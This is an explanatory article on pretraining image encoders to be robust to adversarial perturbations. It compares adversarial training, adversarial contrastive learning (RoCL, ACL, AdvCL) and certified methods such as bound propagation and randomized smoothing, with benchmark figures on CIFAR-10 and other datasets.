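# Adversarial training, adversarial contrastive learning and certified training as ways to pretrain robust features

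## What are robust features, and what is a certified radius?

Adversarial training, adversarial contrastive learning and certified training are ways of training a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input have little effect on its output. All three can be used for pretraining, in which a developer trains one network on a large collection of images and other people reuse it for tasks the developer didn't plan for. They reuse the encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called the feature vector. For each new task, such as telling traffic signs apart, they train a much smaller classifier, called the downstream head, on those vectors. If f is the encoder and g is the head, the predicted label of an image x is g(f(x)).

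*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023), a study of encoders that companies offer as a cloud service, describes two ordinary ways to train an encoder, neither of which takes attackers into account. A developer with labelled images can train a classifier, remove its output layer and use the rest as the encoder. A developer without labels can make two versions of each image by randomly cropping, recolouring or flipping it, then train the encoder to give those two versions similar features and versions of different images dissimilar ones.

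An attacker starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly and adds a small perturbation δ, so that g(f(x + δ)) differs from g(f(x)). The resulting image, called an adversarial example, often looks identical to the original to a person. The usual way to compute δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps that increase the classifier's loss and brings the perturbation back within a size limit after each step. Since the head receives only the feature vector, the attacker has to change the features to change the label. Qu and colleagues therefore consider an encoder more robust the closer f(x + δ) stays to f(x). Robust features in this sense are features that a small malicious change to the image cannot change much.

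### The size of a perturbation

"Small" needs a norm. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values (three per pixel), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and for any perturbation of such an image

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ √3072 · ‖δ‖∞ ≈ 55 · ‖δ‖∞.

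The two norms agree when only one value changes, and they differ by the full factor of 55 when every value changes by the same amount. A shift of 8/255 in every value, which is 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, 25 steps in each of 100 pixels or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels.

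A certified radius means very little unless its norm is stated, because a guarantee can weaken sharply when converted to another norm. A proof that covers every perturbation up to ℓ2 length 0.5 also covers every perturbation up to 0.5/55 in ℓ∞, which is roughly 2.3/255. A proof for ℓ∞ up to 2/255 covers ℓ2 lengths only up to that same 2/255, or 0.008. Converting a radius from one norm to the other and back therefore shrinks it by a factor of 55.

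### Three radii for one image

The true robust radius of a classifier at a given image is the distance from that image to the nearest input with a different predicted label. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) defines it this way and sets it to zero when the classifier mislabels the image itself. It is rarely practical to compute. For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the problem is NP-complete. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) mentions that an exact solver could take several hours on a network with five inputs and 300 neurons.

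So people work from both sides. If an attacker flips the label with a perturbation of size 0.8, the true radius is at most 0.8, and a cleverer attacker may bring that number down. A failed attack gives no such information, a point that *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) makes explicitly: the attacker may simply have missed the perturbation that works. From below comes the certified radius, a size under which somebody has proved that the label cannot change. Hence

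certified radius ≤ true robust radius ≤ smallest perturbation an attacker has found.

The gap between the certified radius and the radius an attack finds can be large. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two in the ℓ∞ norm on ten MNIST images of handwritten digits. For ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those PGD found. For networks trained for certification, the factor was below 1.5. On a regression task with rotated digits, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports attack-found radii that averaged 3.4 times the certified ones. That average covers 82 images and excludes 18 for which the attack reached its search limit. The ratio could reflect a loose proof, a weak attack or both.

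*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because the distance from any input to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny.

### The same bracket for a whole test set

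A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Its certified accuracy at a given size is the share it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least that size. The accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the two, for the same reason that the true radius lies between its two bounds.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured both ends of the range for the same models. The figures below are percentages for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The experiments used the convolutional network CNN7, ℓ∞ perturbations and the deterministic verifier MN-BaB. MTL-IBP is a certified training method whose loss combines an attack with a provable bound.

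| Perturbation (ℓ∞) | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 |
| 2/255 | Certified (MTL-IBP) | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| 8/255 | Certified (MTL-IBP) | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

At 2/255, the worst-case accuracy of the MTL-IBP model is between 64.41% and 67.69%. The range for the PGD-trained model is much wider, from about zero to 72.41%, so that model may well be the more robust of the two, but these numbers can't establish it. The "about zero" is a rough estimate, based on the verifier failing to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and failing to prove robustness doesn't show that an attack would succeed. At 8/255, the certified model's guarantee nearly equals the PGD-trained model's accuracy under attack,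 though another form of adversarial training, EDAC, reached 42.48% under attack in the same benchmark.

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions because a certificate by itself shows only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the model stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### Proof by bound propagation

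One family of certificates works directly on the network's weights. The verifier takes the whole region of allowed inputs and computes bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Mao and colleagues give an example with the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs may lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The sum then lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU output between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2. This proves that y is never negative over this region, without testing individual inputs.

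Plain intervals like these quickly become loose. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the output is their difference. The difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2 because it doesn't track that the two neurons are always equal. These errors accumulate with depth.

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps more of that information. It bounds each neuron's activation function between two straight lines and substitutes those lines backwards through the layers, until every class score lies between two linear functions of the input image. The minimum and maximum of each linear function over a ball of radius ε can be computed with a closed formula. If the lower limit for the predicted class exceeds the upper limit for every other class, no perturbation within ε can change the label. A binary search then finds the largest ε that passes this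 test. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average certified radius against a randomly chosen wrong class was 0.075 in ℓ2 and 0.0017 in ℓ∞, a 44-fold difference.

Verifiers have improved a good deal since 2018. CROWN's descendant α,β-CROWN tunes the enclosing lines by gradient ascent and splits the problem into cases that it bounds separately. It placed first among thirteen tools in the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Large networks are still difficult to verify because, according to Mao and colleagues, the computation required by the strongest verifiers grows exponentially with network size.

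These certificates are deterministic, with no sampling and no error probability. However, Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real-number arithmetic, while networks run in finite precision, so rounding can change the result for a case extremely close to the boundary. Bound propagation also requires access to the weights of both the encoder and the head, which a customer of a cloud service does not have.

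### Proof by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no weights at all. Take any classifier h, for instance the encoder and head together, and build a new classifier from it: add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, let h label every noisy copy, and return the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that if h gives the top label to noisy copies with probability at least p, and p exceeds one half, then the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every perturbation with ℓ2 length below

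R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function (CDF). It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The certified radius comes from the worst possible h. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top label to a share p of the original cloud, the one whose share drops most after the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the top label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖2/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖2 is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The proof holds for any network architecture. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger ℓ2 ball can be certified from the class probabilities alone.

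With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A probability of 0.99 gives about 1.16.

Nobody knows p exactly, however. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, and put into the formula a lower confidence bound with an error probability of 0.001. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, that bound is about 0.897. Even if all 100,000 agree, the bound is only 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. Its Φ⁻¹ is about 3.8, and so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, which is 1.9 for σ = 0.5, however robust the classifier really is. Ten times as many samples would lift the cap only to about 2.2. (The cap also exposes what must be a slip in the 2019 paper, whose summary of results on the ImageNet dataset pairs 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. Zhai and colleagues list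 the same 19% under σ = 1.0.)

The formula above is a simplification that treats all the other classes as one. The full version is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound on the top class's probability and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) stresses that the full version never gives a smaller radius and can certify one when the simple version can't. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, the simple formula certifies no radius and the full one certifies about 0.18. Two groups that certify the same encoder by smoothing could therefore report different numbers if they use different formulas.

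Smoothing's guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier, and the original h may remain as easy to fool as before. The guarantee also holds only with the chosen confidence, here 99.9% per image. Certification is slow as well, and Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network on a graphics card of the time. Qu and colleagues observe that smoothing often yields larger radii than bound propagation and attribute this to its probabilistic guarantee. The two methods also certify different classifiers, so a larger smoothing radius does not show that the original network was more robust.

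### One number for a test set

Certified accuracy depends on the perturbation size, and two models' curves of certified accuracy against perturbation size may cross. Zhai and colleagues therefore also reported the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. The ACR equals the area under the curve, because an image with certified radius 0.6 counts toward certified accuracy at every size from 0 to 0.6 and so adds 0.6 divided by the number of test images to the area.

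Their CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25, a 110-layer network certified by smoothing, had certified accuracies of 81%, 71%, 59% and 43% at ℓ2 perturbation sizes of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and zero at 1.0. The area under straight lines joining those points is 0.53. The reported ACR is 0.556, presumably because the real curve falls only gradually until the sampling cap near 0.95 and then drops sharply.

In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that the field should stop using average certified radius (ACR) for smoothed classifiers. Because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1, raising the top-class probability of an easy image from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising a hard image's from 0 to 0.76. They compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class toy dataset with σ = 1. One always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the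 images with probability 1. The other gives the right answer on every image with probability 0.9. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 noise samples (0.565 against 0.544) and with 200 (0.913 against 0.909), but the lower ACR with 100 (0.750 against 0.756).

The effect also appears in real models. Sun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model at σ = 0.5 while deliberately dropping hard images. Its ACR was 0.760, compared with 0.562 for plain training with noise, but its certified accuracy at radius zero was 59.3%, compared with 68.7%. They recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius instead of ACR, along with the distribution of top-class probabilities when sample counts differ. Qu and colleagues rank encoders by ACR, so a higher-ranked encoder may have larger radii on images that were already easy rather than protect more images.

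## How do adversarial training and adversarial contrastive learning make features robust?

Both methods attack the network during training and adjust it until the attack does less damage. In adversarial training, the attack alters images to make the network predict the wrong label, so every training image needs a correct label. Adversarial contrastive learning needs no labels because its attack instead alters images to make the encoder produce dissimilar features for two versions of the same image.

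### Training against a label-changing attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its label and E for the average over the training data. L is the classification loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that perturbation.

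In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. Each of its steps computes

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Π returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest edge of it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8/255 and α to 2/255 and took seven steps.

One training step starts with a batch of images, each shifted by a random perturbation within the limit. For example, a pixel value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random shift might put it at 103. If a higher value increases the loss, PGD moves it to 105, then 107, then 109, which Π brings back to 108. PGD adjusts all 3,072 values of the image at the same time. After the seventh PGD step, the perturbed images stay fixed, and the training algorithm computes how the loss on them depends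 on the weights and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Danskin's theorem justifies this last step for smooth functions. It shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

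The attack used in training has to be reasonably strong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs little compute because it takes a single step of size ε, but networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against large FGSM perturbations became robust only to those perturbations and not to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image, although they learned the task well from clean images. For CIFAR-10, the team made a residual network ten times wider. It classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly.

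### Keeping the encoder and dropping the output layer

The encoder is this classifier without its output layer. The training loss constrained the features only through that layer. Suppose the output layer computes ten class scores as W·f(x), a weighted sum of the features for each class. For the loss to stay low under attack, W·(f(x + δ) − f(x)) has to stay small. A ResNet-18, a common small residual network, produces 512 features, and the differences between ten class scores depend on at most nine directions in that space. Movement in the other 503 directions does not directly affect the loss. That movement may still be small, because the same earlier layers compute all the features, but a new head for a new task can use those directions.

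Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on clean ImageNet images, but often more accurate on clean images from new datasets after transfer. This is a good reason to reuse an adversarially trained encoder, but it does not show whether the robustness also transfers.

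### Attacks without labels

In contrastive learning, the randomly altered versions of an image are known as views. A small extra network called the projector turns the features of each view into a shorter vector z. For one view z, its partner z⁺ from the same image and views z⁻ from other images, the contrastive loss is

L_con = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ].

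The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The constant τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. If τ = 0.5 and a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to a single other image, the loss is 0.18. If a perturbation changes these similarities to 0.3 and 0.6, the view becomes more similar to the other image than to its partner, and the loss rises to 1.04.

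*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) presents robust contrastive learning (RoCL), in which the attacker tries to raise the contrastive loss. PGD works as before, except that each step follows the gradient of this loss, so the perturbation pushes a view's vector away from its partner's and towards those of other images. The algorithm then treats the attacked view as another view of the same image and trains the encoder to pull all the views together. A second loss term pulls the attacked view towards its clean partner alone. After training, a linear head replaces the projector.

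The choice of attack loss strongly affected robustness. Kim and colleagues also tried attacks that maximised a simple distance between the two vectors, without using other images. Squared distance worked about as well as the contrastive loss, but cosine similarity gave only 9.30% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.27% for the contrastive loss.

The 40.27% is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with a linear head fitted on clean images, under an ℓ∞ PGD attack of size 8/255. Under the same conditions, an ordinary contrastive encoder reached 0.63% and a supervised adversarially trained network 44.50%. When Kim and colleagues fitted the linear head on attacked images instead, with the encoder still fixed, accuracy rose to 47.69%, higher than the supervised network's. With the larger ResNet-50, however, the same procedure gave 45.33%, below the 46.76% from supervised adversarial training.

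### What ACL and AdvCL changed

Clean and attacked images produce different statistics inside a network. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales values by their average and spread, mixes these statistics if both kinds of image pass through it together. Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), introduced in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), keeps these statistics separate. Its dual-stream version compares two clean views with each other and two attacked views with each other, with separate batch-normalisation layers for each stream.

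Jiang and colleagues meant the resulting encoder mainly as a starting point for supervised adversarial training. On a large network, Wide-ResNet-34-10, that combination reached 85.12% clean and 56.72% robust accuracy. This was 0.79 points higher on clean accuracy and 1.26 points higher on robust accuracy than TRADES alone, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked copy.

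A user who has to run adversarial training over the whole encoder for every task gives up much of the convenience of pretraining. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, therefore aimed for an encoder that stays robust under a linear head fitted on clean images. Their method, AdvCL, makes three changes:

- The attack perturbs the whole original image, where RoCL and ACL perturb cropped and recoloured views. A real attacker faces the whole image too.
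- The encoder also has to match a version of the image that contains only its fine detail, obtained by removing the low frequencies.
- An existing encoder sorts the training images into clusters, and the cluster numbers serve as stand-in labels for an additional adversarial training loss.

Almost all of the improvement came from attacking the whole image. A ResNet-18 trained with attacks on both cropped views had 42.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, compared with 50.19% when trained with an attack on the whole image and two clean views. Adding the fine-detail view raised accuracy by a quarter of a point, and removing the stand-in labels from the full method lowered it by about a point and a half. Kim and colleagues had earlier compared original and transformed images as the target when generating RoCL's attacks, and found that the original gave lower accuracy (36.6% against 40.27%).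 The benefit of attacking the whole image may therefore depend on how the rest of the loss uses the attacked image.

Fan and colleagues also tested the older methods under the same conditions, using PGD and Auto-Attack, a set of different attacks that need no manual tuning. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images for a ResNet-18, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Pretraining | Further training | Clean | PGD | Auto-Attack |
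|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | Linear head, clean images | 79.77 | 44.40 | 42.22 |
| RoCL | Linear head, clean images | 79.90 | 39.54 | 28.38 |
| ACL | Linear head, clean images | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 |
| AdvCL | Linear head, clean images | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 |
| Supervised adversarial training | Whole network, attacked images | 79.86 | 49.89 | 46.19 |
| RoCL | Whole network, attacked images | 81.01 | 51.35 | 47.88 |
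| ACL | Whole network, attacked images | 82.19 | 52.82 | 49.27 |
| AdvCL | Whole network, attacked images | 83.62 | 52.77 | 49.77 |

With a linear head, AdvCL leads supervised adversarial training by six points under PGD and by about a third of a point under Auto-Attack. This is best read as a tie, which is still impressive for a method that used no labels in pretraining. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the two are again nearly level under Auto-Attack, at 19.78% and 19.53%. Adversarially training the whole network brings all four encoders within four points of each other, so most of the differences between them disappear when a user has the resources to do this.

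### Labels, cost and fit to the later task

Supervised adversarial training needs a label for each pretraining image, while the contrastive methods can use unlabelled images. Kim and colleagues suggest that more unlabelled data would widen the contrastive methods' advantage, but their experiments used the same number of images for both approaches and so didn't test this.

Both methods take much more compute than ordinary training, which passes each image forwards and backwards through the network once per update. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps does this eight times. AdvCL does it at least nine times, because it takes five attack steps and then processes four versions of the image, not counting the attack on the stand-in labels. If the user later runs adversarial training over the whole encoder, the attacks must be computed again for each new task.

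Supervised adversarial training suits the later task well when that task is the same as the training task, because attacks in both target the class labels. In adversarial contrastive learning, an attack can succeed by making one cat picture resemble another. This wouldn't cause a classification error, but the encoder is still trained to resist it. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) describes earlier work that attributes part of contrastive encoders' vulnerability to such pairs, which the loss pushes apart although they belong to the same class. AdvCL tries to fix this with stand-in labels.

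One might expect the supervised method to lose its advantage on a new dataset, whose labels it never saw. Fan and colleagues took encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear heads for STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Supervised adversarial training then gave 54.70% clean accuracy and 22.26% under Auto-Attack, and AdvCL gave 63.73% and 25.74%. AdvCL is ahead on both counts. But if one asks what share of the correctly classified images survives the attack, the answer is about 41% for the supervised encoder and 40% for AdvCL, down from 53% for both on CIFAR-10. AdvCL's better features for the new task, rather than any extra resistance, seem to explain its lead here. ACL did better on this measure, at 45%. (Later training of the encoder itself can erode robustness too, which is a separate problem.)

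Several groups have since refined the contrastive approach. Çağatan and colleagues list DeACL (2022), which first trains an ordinary contrastive encoder and then uses adversarial training to distil it into a robust one. Luo and colleagues (2023) attributed the remaining shortfall to heavy cropping and recolouring, and reached results comparable to supervised training by varying the strength of these changes during training. Xu and colleagues (2023) made adversarial contrastive learning computationally feasible on ImageNet by training on a selected subset of the images. In 2025, Çağatan and colleagues concluded that label-free adversarial training still performs worse than supervised adversarial training, a more pessimistic conclusion than the AdvCL and Luo results suggest.

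### What low loss under attack promises

If the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula were known exactly, it could be used to prove that a prediction is robust. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the maximum loss over all permitted perturbations is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct label's probability stays above one half, so no permitted perturbation can change the prediction.

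PGD doesn't deliver that maximum. It delivers the loss at one perturbation it happened to find, and

loss at the PGD perturbation ≤ maximum loss over all permitted perturbations.

Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas a proof of robustness needs an upper bound. It gives the network low average loss on the training images against the attack used in training, but it doesn't bound the loss that another attack could cause, even on the same images with the same norm and ε. Adversarial contrastive methods are further from a guarantee because they minimize a contrastive loss rather than the classification loss.

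Mądry and colleagues made a serious argument that the gap is small in practice. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were all very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much worse perturbations than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated, much worse ones might exist. In their results, robust accuracy also fell when the attack used more steps or more runs. Their CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against 20. Their network for MNIST digits, trained with ε = 0.3, had 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps.

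Other defences have fared much worse. Mądry and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Shaham and colleagues that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could really be that robust. Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, but in 2016 Carlini and Wagner showed that it doesn't provide robustness. A year later they bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues cite the finding by Athalye and colleagues that many defences looked robust only because they masked the gradient. Harmful perturbations still existed, but attacks could no longer find them by following the gradient.

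RoCL is a milder example. Kim and colleagues tested it with more PGD steps, and its accuracy barely changed, from 40.27% at 20 steps to 39.74% at 100. Running the same attack for longer was a poor check, because when Fan and colleagues switched from PGD to Auto-Attack, their RoCL encoder fell eleven points, from 39.54% to 28.38%, while the supervised one lost only two.

The original RoCL results may contain a hint of gradient masking. Kim and colleagues reported that RoCL resisted types of perturbation it hadn't trained on. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, its accuracy was 63.82%, compared with 59.26% for the supervised network. At size 0.25, however, RoCL was behind, with 66.39% to the supervised network's 72.26%. Doubling the permitted perturbation therefore lowered the supervised network's accuracy by 13 points and RoCL's by less than three. Fan and colleagues list attacks that stop improving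 as the limit grows among the symptoms of masked gradients. RoCL's small drop doesn't prove masking, but it makes me trust the ℓ2 comparison less.

In another example from the same paper, Kim and colleagues proposed averaging a RoCL encoder's features over many random crops and recolourings at test time, which resembles randomized smoothing but comes without a proof of robustness. The averaged classifier's accuracy was 66.86% on adversarial images made for a different network, but 33.24% under an attack that took the randomness into account.

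### Encoders with no robust training

Modern pretraining may provide some robustness without these methods. Çağatan and colleagues compared seven publicly available ResNet-50 encoders, trained on ImageNet without labels or attacks, with an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 trained on the same dataset. They concluded that the label-free encoders are generally more robust in classification. Averaged over 34 attacks, the best of them, MoCoV3, kept 40.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 34.5% for the supervised network.

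The averages are high because they include many attacks that barely work. For example, an attack that changes a single pixel left every encoder within about three points of its clean accuracy. ℓ∞ PGD attacks did far more damage. The supplement to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* lists them at sizes 0.25 and 1 without a unit. These are almost certainly steps on the 0-to-255 scale, since a change of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale could turn any image into any other. At size 1, an eighth of the perturbation that adversarial training usually targets, the best of the eight encoders kept 1.5% accuracy and the supervised one kept 0.37%.

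A real attacker would use the attack that works, so the lowest figure is a better measure of security than the mean. By that measure, none of these encoders has any robustness worth comparing. Even the averages only partly support the paper's conclusion, because three of the seven label-free encoders (DINO, SimCLR and SwAV) scored below the supervised one. The ranking also depends on the choice of attack. With linear heads on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the supervised encoder was the most accurate under the weaker FGSM attack.

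### Defending an encoder after its release

Many users start from a public encoder whose training they didn't control. An attacker can download the same encoder and construct perturbations that disturb its features, without knowing the user's task. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, designed a defence against such attacks called ZePAD. It combines two public encoders, which the user adversarially tunes, with a third that the user trains on clean images from their task. Each encoder has its own head, and the final prediction is a weighted average that gives more weight to more confident heads. For example, a head that gives its top class a probability of 0.9 has about six times the weight of one that gives its top class 0.5.

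Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD on ResNet-18 encoders from eleven pretraining methods, against an attack called AdvEncoder with a limit of 10/255, presumably in ℓ∞. For encoders pretrained and used on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack rose from 22.41% to 78.27%, while clean accuracy changed little, from 93.34% to 93.57%. Clean accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, rose from 66.41% to 94.59%. The SVHN gain probably has little to do with the defence, because the baseline was an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10, while ZePAD includes one trained on SVHN.

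The paper also claims that a single round of adversarial tuning will serve all later tasks. The robustness does carry over to other datasets, but it is weaker there. On SVHN, the defended encoders had 86.97% accuracy under attack after tuning on SVHN and 59.47% after tuning on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.11% for the undefended encoders.

The 78% isn't comparable to the 42.57% that AdvCL kept under Auto-Attack, because Auto-Attack works against the complete classifier, head included, while ZePAD's usual attacker knows only one public encoder. Even in what Lei and colleagues call the white-box setting, the attacker knows the two public encoders but not the third, and they report no attack that works through all three encoders and the weighting together. In their ablation on a set of animal photographs, combining three encoders without any adversarial tuning raised accuracy under attack from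 35.46% to 59.40%, and tuning raised it to 74.71%. More than half of the improvement came from adding encoders the attack wasn't built for, so an attacker who includes them could remove much of that gain.

The comparison with older defences is not very informative either. In the STL-10 experiment with a SimCLR encoder, the PGD adversarial training baseline classified only 22.19% of clean images correctly, which left little accuracy for an attack to reduce. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, reached 87.3%. The weak baseline suggests poor tuning more than a limit of adversarial training.

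## How can an encoder be pretrained so that its robustness can be proved?

A proof of robustness has to cover every permitted perturbation, including those that no attack has found. Certified pretraining therefore controls a quantity that bounds the effect of all of them. Developers choose this quantity based on the certificate they want to compute later.

| Training | What it improves | Certificate it serves |
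|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm regularisation | How little the layers can stretch a perturbation | Bound propagation, ℓ2 |
| Lipschitz-constrained layers | The gap between class scores, in a network that can't stretch a perturbation at all | Score gap divided by √2, ℓ2 |
| Interval bound propagation | The worst class scores that the bounds allow | Bound propagation, usually ℓ∞ |
| Pretraining on noisy images | How stable the features are under Gaussian noise | Randomized smoothing, ℓ2 |

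Even after this training, proving robustness requires computing a certificate for each image with the finished network. The same computation gives an equally valid radius for an encoder that had no robust training, though that radius is usually close to zero. Certified pretraining only makes the radius larger. Fine-tuning the encoder invalidates the old radii, so the user has to compute new ones.

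### Penalising the product of spectral norms

The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. A linear layer computes Wx + b, so an input change δ changes its output by Wδ, which is at most ‖W‖ times as long as δ. Convolutions are linear too, so the same holds for them. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. For an encoder with n such layers, it follows that

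‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖2 ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖ · ‖δ‖2.

If five layers each have a norm of 2, the norms multiply to 32, so a perturbation of length 0.1 could move the features by up to 3.2. If each norm is 1, the product is 1, and the same perturbation moves the features by at most 0.1.

Qu and colleagues add this product to the ordinary pretraining loss:

total loss = average loss on the batch + λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖.

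The average loss can be the classification loss, if there are labels, or the contrastive loss of a label-free method such as MoCo. The constant λ, 0.00075 by default, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's effect on each layer depends on the norms of the other layers. Lowering one of the five norms by 0.01 lowers their product by 0.16 if all five are 2, but by only 0.01 if all five are 1. The penalty therefore matters most while the encoder can still stretch perturbations a great deal.

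Qu and colleagues estimate the spectral norms by power iteration, because computing every one exactly after each update would be slow. Power iteration starts from a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector closer to the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is the factor by which W lengthens the vector. Suppose W stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and the perpendicular direction by a factor of 1, and the vector starts halfway between them. The estimate is 1.58 at the start, 1.96 after one round and 1.997 after two. Qu and colleagues run ten rounds for every batch.

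These estimates approach the true norm from below, and Brau and colleagues warn that dividing by an underestimated norm makes a certificate's radius too large. The certificates in *REaaS* don't have this problem, because Qu and colleagues use the estimates only for training. They then run CROWN on the encoder to bound how far each image's features can move.

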